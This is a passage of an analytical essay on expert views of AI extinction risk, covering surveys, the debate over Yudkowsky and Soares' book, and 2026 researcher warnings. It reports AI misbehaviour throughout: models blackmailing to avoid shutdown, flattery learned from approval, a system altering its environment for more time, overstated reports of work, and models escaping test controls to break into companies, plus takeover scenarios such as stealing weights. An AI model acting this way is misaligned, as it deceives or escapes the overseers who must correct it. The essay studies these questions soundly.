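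The groups differ most on whether the risks are overstated and whether an off switch would work. They are surprisingly close on whether machines will come to want to preserve themselves. Academics and engineers seem to accept much of the argument that AI could be dangerous, but to expect that people could still shut it off. Even the safety researchers were fairly moderate on policy, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" when "never" was also an option.

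The averages in the safety column almost certainly come from only seven people, because all nine are whole numbers divided by seven. Field had 111 respondents, but the percentages he gives for their occupations fit 86 answers, of which eight would be from safety researchers. The safety group's average of 1.57 on whether risks are overstated is 11 ÷ 7, which could be three people who strongly disagreed and four who disagreed. One more safety researcher who strongly agreed would have raised it to 2.0. With so few people, most of them from a single fellowship, the size of the gap is very uncertain, though its direction is believable.

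In Field's survey, 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, and it is central to most arguments for AI takeover. As safety researchers would expect, respondents who knew the term better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Similarly, 15 per cent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

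Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have a reason to read about it. And the terms he tested are the jargon of a small community, so familiarity with them may partly measure whether someone belongs to it.

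Field's survey included a better test of whether ignorance of the arguments is the main obstacle to concern. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine piece about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings should have moved people more than the magazine piece did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to show that any of the texts had an effect. The test was weak, because only 87 people reached this stage and a few paragraphs can't make up for years of not reading the literature, but it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

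In the much larger AI Impacts sample, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. The difference should have been large if unfamiliarity explained most of the gap between AI researchers at large and safety specialists.

Field's numbers are too small to show that ignorance explains either the safety researchers' worry or the other researchers' lack of it. The safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, especially its harder parts, so a sceptic could just as fairly say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

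### Forecasters and months of debate

In 2026, researchers at MIT tried to improve on one-off surveys by questioning 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between. The study defined catastrophe much more broadly than LEAP did, so its probabilities would be higher even if both panels expected the same things to happen. Comparing its results with LEAP's 10 per cent therefore doesn't show which group is more pessimistic.

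In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put superforecasters and specialists in teams for several months and paid them for changing other people's minds with good arguments. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the same event as in LEAP, the figures were 12 and about 2 per cent. The experts therefore thought extinction about a quarter as likely as the lesser catastrophe. If the same ratio held for LEAP's panel, its 10 per cent would correspond to a 2 or 3 per cent risk of extinction, though that is a rough inference from a different set of people.

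The individual estimates behind those medians varied widely. Excluding a few people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of the experts and superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI between about one in a million and 37 per cent.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

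Both groups had read the arguments and questioned one another about them for weeks, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain their disagreement. They may have disagreed partly about how soon AI would cause harm. When asked whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group gave a median probability of 40 per cent and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

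## Would a superintelligence disregard human interests? The disputed steps

People who spent eight weeks debating AI risk still disagreed enormously at the end, so it is worth finding out which steps of the argument they reject. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the whole case for near-certainty in one place, and many safety researchers have since said in public where they stop agreeing. Without its parables, the case has five premises:

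1. Training does not give an AI system the goals its makers intend.
2. Almost all the other goals it could end up with give human welfare no weight.
3. A system with such goals gains by taking resources and removing obstacles, including people.
4. It would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Nobody gets a chance to learn from the first failure.

If all five hold, anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone, including themselves. According to *IABIED Book Review*, a long essay on the book's arguments and the replies to them, Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to aim such a machine at any goal, so it makes no difference who builds it. This worries them more than villains or badly worded instructions do.

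### Two older ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "orthogonality thesis" in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The standard example is a superintelligence that wants only paperclips. If Bostrom is right, nobody can count on a machine to become kind just because it is intelligent enough. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a parable about intelligent birds who care whether the number of stones in a nest is prime, as instinctively as people care about murder.

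The orthogonality thesis is only about whether a superintelligence could disregard human interests, not how likely it is to do so. Engineers try to make that outcome less likely through training, and a researcher can accept the thesis completely and still expect them to succeed.

The other idea is instrumental convergence, which many respondents to Field's survey had never heard of. It holds that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, much as people with different ambitions all have a use for money. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, because each of these would help it win more games. Bostrom's 2012 paper extends the argument to almost any final goal,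 and its list of useful means also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter and improving one's technology.

This reasoning applies only to a system that plans ahead and acts to bring about some state of the world. A program that answers one question and stops has little use for resources. But companies are trying to build agents that work on long tasks by themselves, because such agents are useful and profitable.

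### Does training instil the intended goals?

Engineers can reward what a system does, but they can't directly specify what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" only in the sense that a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes their example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to want red barns, but it might equally come to want bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner, since any of these wants would lead it to paint the barn.

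*IABIED Book Review* describes a simple case of this that researchers produced in 2022. They rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, and during training they always put the coin at the end of the level. When they later moved it to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Training couldn't separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end, because both had earned the same reward.

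The book relies more on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people didn't come to care about doing so. They came to like sweet food and sex, which used to help spread their genes, and once they were clever enough they invented sucralose and contraception.

Paul Christiano thinks selective breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because developers can choose what to reward and check the results as they go. If someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the range of behaviour humans now show. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the breeding, it might keep working until abilities were far beyond today's. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, adds that developers can put a system in deliberately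 awkward situations, partly inspect its internal workings, and train away any desire for power. Evolution did none of this, and it favoured the desire for power.

One MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied with the example of tigers. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers evolved to be hard for deer to see but stayed bright orange to human eyes. Selection controls only the traits that someone or something checks. Pug breeders got the face they wanted but also caused breathing problems they didn't want, even though they started from a familiar animal, and an AI system is a much less familiar starting point. MIRI's side doesn't rely only on evolution, though, and Harms, in *Max Harms's Shortform*, agrees with MacAskill that the comparison is informative but of limited value.

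A critic on LessWrong then objected that the tiger argument makes training sound more chaotic than it is, because neural networks favour simple patterns and separate training runs tend to arrive at similar ones. On this view, the difficulty is choosing the right training data, which researchers can study by experiment before anyone builds a superintelligence. The critic still found the situation terrifying and had given copies of the book to two mathematics professors. MIRI's defenders answered that nobody knows how to choose the right data either. That may be true, but an unsolved research problem justifies near-certainty of catastrophe less than an outcome nobody could control would.

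### What today's models show

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, gives a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, will be enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and trainers adjust the first model until it scores well with the second. He thinks the models trained this way so far are friendly. He discounts Anthropic's experiments in which leading models used blackmail to avoid being shut down, because Google DeepMind traced such behaviour to confusion about what the models were supposed to do. He adds that the models did not resist shutdown when told not to.

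Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned and that models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm when they go wrong. He mentions Microsoft's hostile early chatbot Sydney, a version of ChatGPT that began flattering users because its training rewarded human approval, and a system from the company Sakana that altered its own environment to get more time to work. Training on approval also teaches a model to please its raters, whatever they believe. Harms writes that if slaveholders had used this method, the model would have learned to argue for slavery.

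Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if ordinary training produced dangerous goals, models would by now have seriously considered a takeover in the reasoning they write down before answering, and they haven't. Harms wouldn't expect them to, because thinking about a takeover can't help a model in training and so earns no reward. He also expects the first such thoughts to sound harmless, such as a model deciding that it should reach more people in order to help them.

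Greenblatt has argued that current models are misaligned, partly because they oversell their work and judge poorly whether they have finished a task. One reader thought most of these failures showed a lack of skill that further progress would fix. A model that wrongly reports success may be bad at checking its work, or it may have learned to report success because training rewarded such reports. The same transcript can fit either explanation.

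Most of these examples date from 2025 or earlier, so they involve weaker systems than today's. They are decent evidence that training can make a model behave well in familiar situations but often fails to in unfamiliar ones. Neither side has observed a model that could seize power.

### Would a misaligned AI care about people slightly?

Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals, though they admit they can't predict which ones. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to being confident that you will lose a lottery without knowing the winning number. The comparison works if training picks goals more or less at random from a huge range, with hardly any of them good for people. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem", so a machine would keep them only if it cared about them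 in particular.

Christiano's best-known objection is that even a tiny amount of this care could be enough to keep humans alive, and Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover also relies on this point. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 20 times as much energy as humanity uses today, so a machine that controlled a whole star could keep everyone alive with a tiny share of its energy. Christiano thinks people would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures, and he reads Yudkowsky and Soares as giving a 90 per cent chance that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He finds that confidence strange. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they do care about weaker creatures. AI systems also learn from text by people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for seeming kind.

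Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, those now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that human kindness works the way Christiano describes. He says he might spend five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same money could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. He would be improving the fish to suit his own values, and an AI might do the same to people. He thinks most ways an AI could care slightly about humans would end with humans dead, though he isn't sure he would put this above 90 per cent.

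On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky add that a machine's preferences would interfere with one another. For example, people who want to preserve nature might still eliminate mosquitoes that kill children if they could. A machine that shared every human value except a desire for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. One that wanted to respect human values might enforce those of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

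Transformer's reviewer complained that the book does not convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around. The pessimists answered a similar argument about horses by saying that horses outlasted their economic use because some people enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having people around would be safe in the same way, but nobody yet knows how to build one.

As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents. For instance, people needed to trade favours, they understood others by imagining themselves in the same position, and many were religious. Yudkowsky thinks an AI has almost no chance of turning out kind because its history would be different. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that humans might be a fluke if kindness had one cause, but a trait with ten separate causes is more likely to appear elsewhere, since another kind of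 mind would have its own causes and the differences would tend to average out.

He does find one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped people's feelings mostly while they were not very intelligent, but developers keep training AI systems as they become smarter. If kindness reduced a system's performance in training even slightly, enough training would eventually remove it. Competition could have the same effect later, if the AI systems that devoted the least to humans gained the most resources.

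Christiano has the better argument against near-certainty, because even a small chance that a superintelligence would care slightly about humans makes "everyone dies" an overstatement. This is little comfort, since he thinks a takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He thinks that raising this figure to 100 per cent hardly strengthens the case for preventing a takeover, and that it draws pessimists into arguments where they look unreasonable.

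### Why it would seize power

Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if machines don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect". Harms describes how training could make an AI this ambitious. In most tasks, an AI that loses time or computing power is more likely to fail, and trainers penalise failure. A system that generalises from thousands of such tasks might come to want safety, knowledge and power for their own sake.

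Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument assumes a machine with a goal it can never satisfy. Most people's aims don't require conquering the Earth, and he sees no good reason to expect that training a model to be helpful will produce an insatiable one. MacAskill wants developers to make sure it doesn't. Robert Wiblin reports that MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and setting up institutions through which people could make credible contracts with them.

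Suppose, for illustration, that a modest, guaranteed payment gives an AI 90 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever have, while a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. It should rebel only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. An AI with unlimited wants would accept much worse odds.

Rob Bensinger, who replied to MacAskill with help from colleagues at MIRI, thinks such a deal would hold only while the AI was weak. Once the AI was confident enough of winning, its promise would no longer restrain it, and he thinks AI systems are very unlikely to value keeping promises for its own sake. Humans left in charge might also build a bolder rival, so a cautious AI might consider it safer to seize power. In the example, this risk would lower the AI's satisfaction from keeping the deal, so a smaller chance of success would be enough for it to rebel.

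Harms, who works on "corrigibility" at MIRI, thinks ambition in AI systems may be avoidable. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown, and he hopes someone can build AI systems that don't want power strongly enough to fight for it. But he says the methods don't exist yet and companies have strong reasons to make their agents as effective as possible.

### Who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's chances against a superintelligence to those of an 1825 cavalry regiment against a modern army. They argue that a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has discovered yet. In their story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gets access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

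Kraus thinks each obstacle in the story is also an opportunity for defence. AI companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap, fast models could watch a more powerful model for signs of scheming. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of which might help people stop the more powerful model. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either.

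Bentham's Bulldog points out that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, couldn't have conquered the world, especially without a body. Harms agrees that intelligence alone isn't enough, since people also needed money, labour and teamwork to reach the Moon. But he thinks an ambitious AI could get all of these by earning money, recruiting people and operating many machines at once. It wouldn't need exotic weapons, because robots with guns would be enough. It might not need violence either, if it could persuade people to hand over control or offer them pleasures so absorbing that they stopped having children.

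The two sides disagree partly because they have machines of different power in mind. Better security and monitoring might well stop a system only moderately smarter than people. Even Bentham's Bulldog gives people only a 20 per cent chance against a machine that can outthink all of humanity together.

### Is there only one try?

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail. Steven Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls the Mars Polar Lander, a mission costing over $100 million, which seems to have crashed because its designers hadn't foreseen conditions they could only approximate on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare aligning a superintelligence to running a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction can escalate faster than operators can respond, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent searches for the one flaw that everyone else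 has missed. They think alignment would combine all these difficulties.

The most common objection from safety researchers is that there will be many tries before the one that matters. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's talk of a "first critical try" plays down how much researchers can learn from earlier, survivable failures. MacAskill imagines people aligning a system slightly below human level, then working with that system to align the next one, and so on, so that each step is small and nobody has to align a superintelligence unaided. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier complained that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she wrote that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from the systems before it.

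Bensinger answered with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it becomes large enough for the general to stage a coup. His loyalty before that day is poor evidence that he will stay loyal, because an earlier coup would have failed. AI progress could be just as smooth and still reach such a point. Bensinger points out that the book's own disaster story is gradual, with AI stalling for a while at about human level. He thinks slow progress improves the odds about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

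This is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that people would learn too little during that progress. Someone who could read the general's letters, question his officers and replace him every month would know a good deal about his loyalty before the dangerous day.

The founders of Mechanize, an AI company, object, more basically, that nobody can test a theory of how AI systems acquire goals in time if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. The pessimists can use the general's story to explain why, but the lack of a test makes it harder for others to share their confidence.

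MacAskill's ladder also depends on AI systems that help with alignment research. Yudkowsky doubts that people could tell good help from bad. He said effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, and nobody could work out who was right, even though he considers both of them honest. He argued that people would do worse at judging an alien mind that might be lying. Harms compares alignment with banking software, where checking 90 per cent of the code doesn't make the money safe. He adds that if people could verify that the helper was aligned, they would already have solved the problem.

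Kraus finds it hard to rule out AI systems that are clever enough to have useful ideas but still reliably avoid killing anyone. Bensinger suspects there is no such middle ground, and that a weak helper would be stumped or confidently wrong. Bensinger's view seems too sweeping, because a system needn't solve the whole problem to speed up the people working on it.

How much time they will have is also uncertain. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI completely takes over AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one. He puts the chance of a much larger jump at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. In 2018 Christiano, one of the people who did most to popularise the idea of gradual progress, put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30 per cent. In 2022 he said he might raise it to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later lost.

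### Multiplying the premises

Even people who find each premise convincing should be less sure of the conclusion, because it needs all five to be true:

- at 95 per cent each: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent;
- at 60 per cent each: 0.60⁵ ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent.

Someone who thinks each step is more likely than not can therefore still think the conclusion is very unlikely. A person would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each step to be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion.

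Bentham's Bulldog does a similar calculation with his own list of ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. He gives a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70 per cent that ordinary training aligns them, 70 per cent that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60 per cent that a frightening near-miss leads governments to shut them down in time, and 20 per cent that the machines couldn't win. The chance that none of these holds is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. He considers even that an insane risk and urges readers to work on alignment.

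Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in such sums the "multiple-stage fallacy". Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and people seldom revise their estimates enough. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of five premises has a 95 per cent chance of being true if it is hard and a 25 per cent chance if it is easy. Each premise on its own is then 60 per cent likely. But if the first is true, controlling AI is probably hard, and the chance of the second rises to about 80 per cent. The chance that all five are true is 39 per cent (half of 0.95⁵ plus half of 0.25⁵), almost five times the 8 per cent given by simple multiplication (0.6⁵).

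A list of stages can also leave out other routes to disaster. Harms mentions deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many obedient ones, and people gradually losing out to machines in an economy they no longer control.

Safety also depends on several things going right. Harms writes that a near-miss would save humanity only if an AI did something frightening, people noticed, they united against it, they won, and they then kept a more or less permanent ban on a technology that already existed. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 33 per cent, well below the 60 per cent that Bentham's Bulldog gives. Harms also shows that multiplying probabilities in this way can produce almost any result. A 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years sounds safe, but it implies a 63 per cent chance that humanity is destroyed within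 the century.

These are good reasons to distrust a very low estimate, but they don't justify a very high one. Bensinger argued that MacAskill's optimism depends on a set of assumptions, and that nobody could be more than 90 per cent confident in all of them, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that he doesn't hold several of those assumptions, and that "10% chance of ruin" isn't what the book argues. A 10 per cent chance supports the claim that the risk is serious, which MacAskill doesn't dispute.

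Harms doesn't think the book should make anyone nearly certain of doom. He writes that the pessimism at MIRI comes from years of looking for solutions and failing, and that a non-expert who ended up as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book would be making a mistake. He thinks it's fair to call Yudkowsky overconfident, but he also thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5 per cent, if superintelligence is built, is either overconfident or uninformed.

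### Where the field agrees and where it divides

The surveys didn't ask safety researchers about each of these premises separately, so the published debate is the best evidence of where they stand. *IABIED Book Review* concludes that informed critics mostly dispute how hard alignment is, and that people who have thought seriously about the subject seem to generally accept the book's other main claims: that superintelligence is possible, enormously powerful and deadly if misaligned. Given Christiano's argument about slight care, the review overstates agreement with the last claim, but the rest of its conclusion fits the published debate well.

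Hardly any of the book's critics in the field claim that intelligence guarantees good goals. Most accept that many goals would give a machine some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, although they disagree about whether training could keep that tendency weak. Few think humanity would win a fight with a true superintelligence.

Researchers disagree about how far training will miss its target, whether an AI that misses it would care about people even slightly, and whether people can learn enough from weaker systems. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6 per cent depends heavily on alignment. It would rise to only 3.6 per cent if he became certain that somebody would build superintelligent agents and that they could win, but to 23 per cent if he lowered each of his two chances of solving alignment from 70 per cent to 10.

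MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent and favours trying every technical or political measure that might help. His own estimate is near the lower end, but he says Christiano, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris share the broad picture. Yudkowsky and Soares built their book around the claim that superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Shlegeris objects that this claim is much stronger than it needed to be and that they failed to justify it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has advised on grants for AI safety, once asked MIRI what it could offer that newer organisations couldn't, and was told "moral clarity". He wrote that most people in AI safety, including himself, are "uncertain and confused".

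## What prominent researchers said in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI made headlines many times by saying that AI could kill everyone. Almost all of them were claiming that the risk was serious. Some were also describing what their colleagues believe, which is much harder for a reader to check. The coverage could make it seem that the whole field expected to die, because uncertain and confused people seldom make headlines.

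### The week Jacob Coxon resigned

Two OpenAI leaders had expressed unease a few days earlier. On Sunday 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He called a race towards it risky and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). Two days later Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure, as Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports.

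Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few hours later. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". He said that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that many executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he didn't call it fake.

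Evan Hubinger replied in under an hour and a half, according to the post timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote "Jacob is correct" and gave his estimate of over 10 per cent. Their predictions differ slightly, because Coxon's deadline is around 2030 and Hubinger's is 2036. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more worried. A colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

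In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave two main reasons. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, they might make more algorithmic progress in six months than people have made in nearly a decade. Companies also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents showed that this second worry was more than theoretical. In a footnote, he put the risk of losing control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three.

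Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the same day that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

| Who | Statement | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on X | people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | serious-risk, attributed to others |
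| Coxon, to the BBC | "a strong chance that we could all die" soon, unless progress slows | serious-risk, perhaps likely-catastrophe |
| Hubinger | over 10% chance of extinction within ten years | serious-risk |
| Marks | developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad | serious-risk, attributed to others |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | humanity will be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes | near likely-catastrophe, if he meant existential ones |
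| Christiano | 15% chance of losing control within three years | serious-risk |
| Christiano | expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment | likely-catastrophe, on that condition |
| Hinton | 10% chance of extinction is reasonable | serious-risk |

Nobody in the table makes the near-certainty claim or says that a superintelligence would by default give human interests no weight, though Christiano's worry about reward is related to the second claim. The most pessimistic remarks are also among the vaguest. The "strong chance" in Coxon's BBC interview, quoted in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026), could mean 20 per cent or 80 per cent. Wolfe wrote that he didn't know what his probability of literal extinction was.

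News reports blurred some of these differences. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) counts Christiano among the pioneers, but Christiano warned about losing control. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote on the Wednesday morning that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat. Christiano's statement about the "very near term" appeared that afternoon.

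### What insiders know about their colleagues

Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Coxon and Marks gave much the same account, and the four have experience of three companies between them. They have heard conversations that outsiders haven't, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the serious-risk claim is widely held inside the companies.

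The Zeteo quotes are poor evidence of how widespread this view is. They come from nine people, including Coxon, while the leading companies employ hundreds of safety staff. Employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to post. Two earlier surveys also suggest that people in the field tend to overestimate how pessimistic their colleagues are.

Turner's 2026 post also shows that a person can back such a statement without committing to much. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, he had rejected the standard takeover story and said that an AI might seize power only if a person told it to. His post is consistent with that view, because it describes what many researchers believe, and because an AI following someone's orders could still kill everyone.

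Marketing looks like a weak explanation for what the researchers believe, though plenty of people doubted that their fear was real. LaBossiere, a philosopher, suggests that talk of extinction could help the big AI companies obtain regulations that new competitors can't afford to meet. But Coxon told Curi and Caputo that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his own equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the industry are just as concerned. Even if the researchers are sincere, they could be wrong.

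The size of a post's audience doesn't show how many people agree with it. Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was good, because the public had turned against data centres that spring. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea that people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, but either way it can make agreement look much wider than it is.

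### Hope about alignment, and doubts about the question

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI are more hopeful. They say that more capable models mostly follow users' intentions better, though the failures can do more damage, and they hope that such models will work out how to make their successors safe. Pachocki shares this hope but still wants to slow down.

Christiano is counting on something similar, with less confidence. According to the summary introducing *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. If three methods each had a 40 per cent chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one would work is 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). But methods developed on the same kind of model, with the same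 blind spots, would probably fail together more often than independent ones.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger seriously, has said more than most about what success would look like. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he describes his picture of how the alignment problem "gets solved at a technical level", while noting that much outside the technical part is also crucial. This picture is not a prediction that companies will carry out the solution in time.

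Other researchers dismiss estimates of the probability as guesses. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports that Yann LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess, though he also calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in a passage that Shendruk quotes, that people who forecast extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, told Fortune (2026) that the chance is "not zero" and that saying anything more specific would be guessing. She still thinks it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk, so she roughly accepts the serious-risk claim without giving a number.

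In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of change more than the technology does. They are disputing the condition in the near-certainty claim, that superintelligence gets built. Someone could agree with them and put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, or at nearly nothing.

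Computer security specialists had a more practical objection. One of the incidents that moved Coxon to speak was a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He wouldn't predict the future, and he thinks alignment looks much harder than his own job. In July, Anthropic described three break-ins by its Claude models mainly as operational failures, but in September, after finding a fourth, it focused on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The break-ins are a reason to improve security whichever explanation is right, but they are evidence for a later catastrophe only if the same recklessness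 would persist in much more capable systems.

A scientist at the RAND research institute, writing in Scientific American, doubted that percentage estimates of extinction risk help governments make policy. The RAND team studied whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. This approach at least breaks the problem into steps people can examine.

### Low risk now, high risk later

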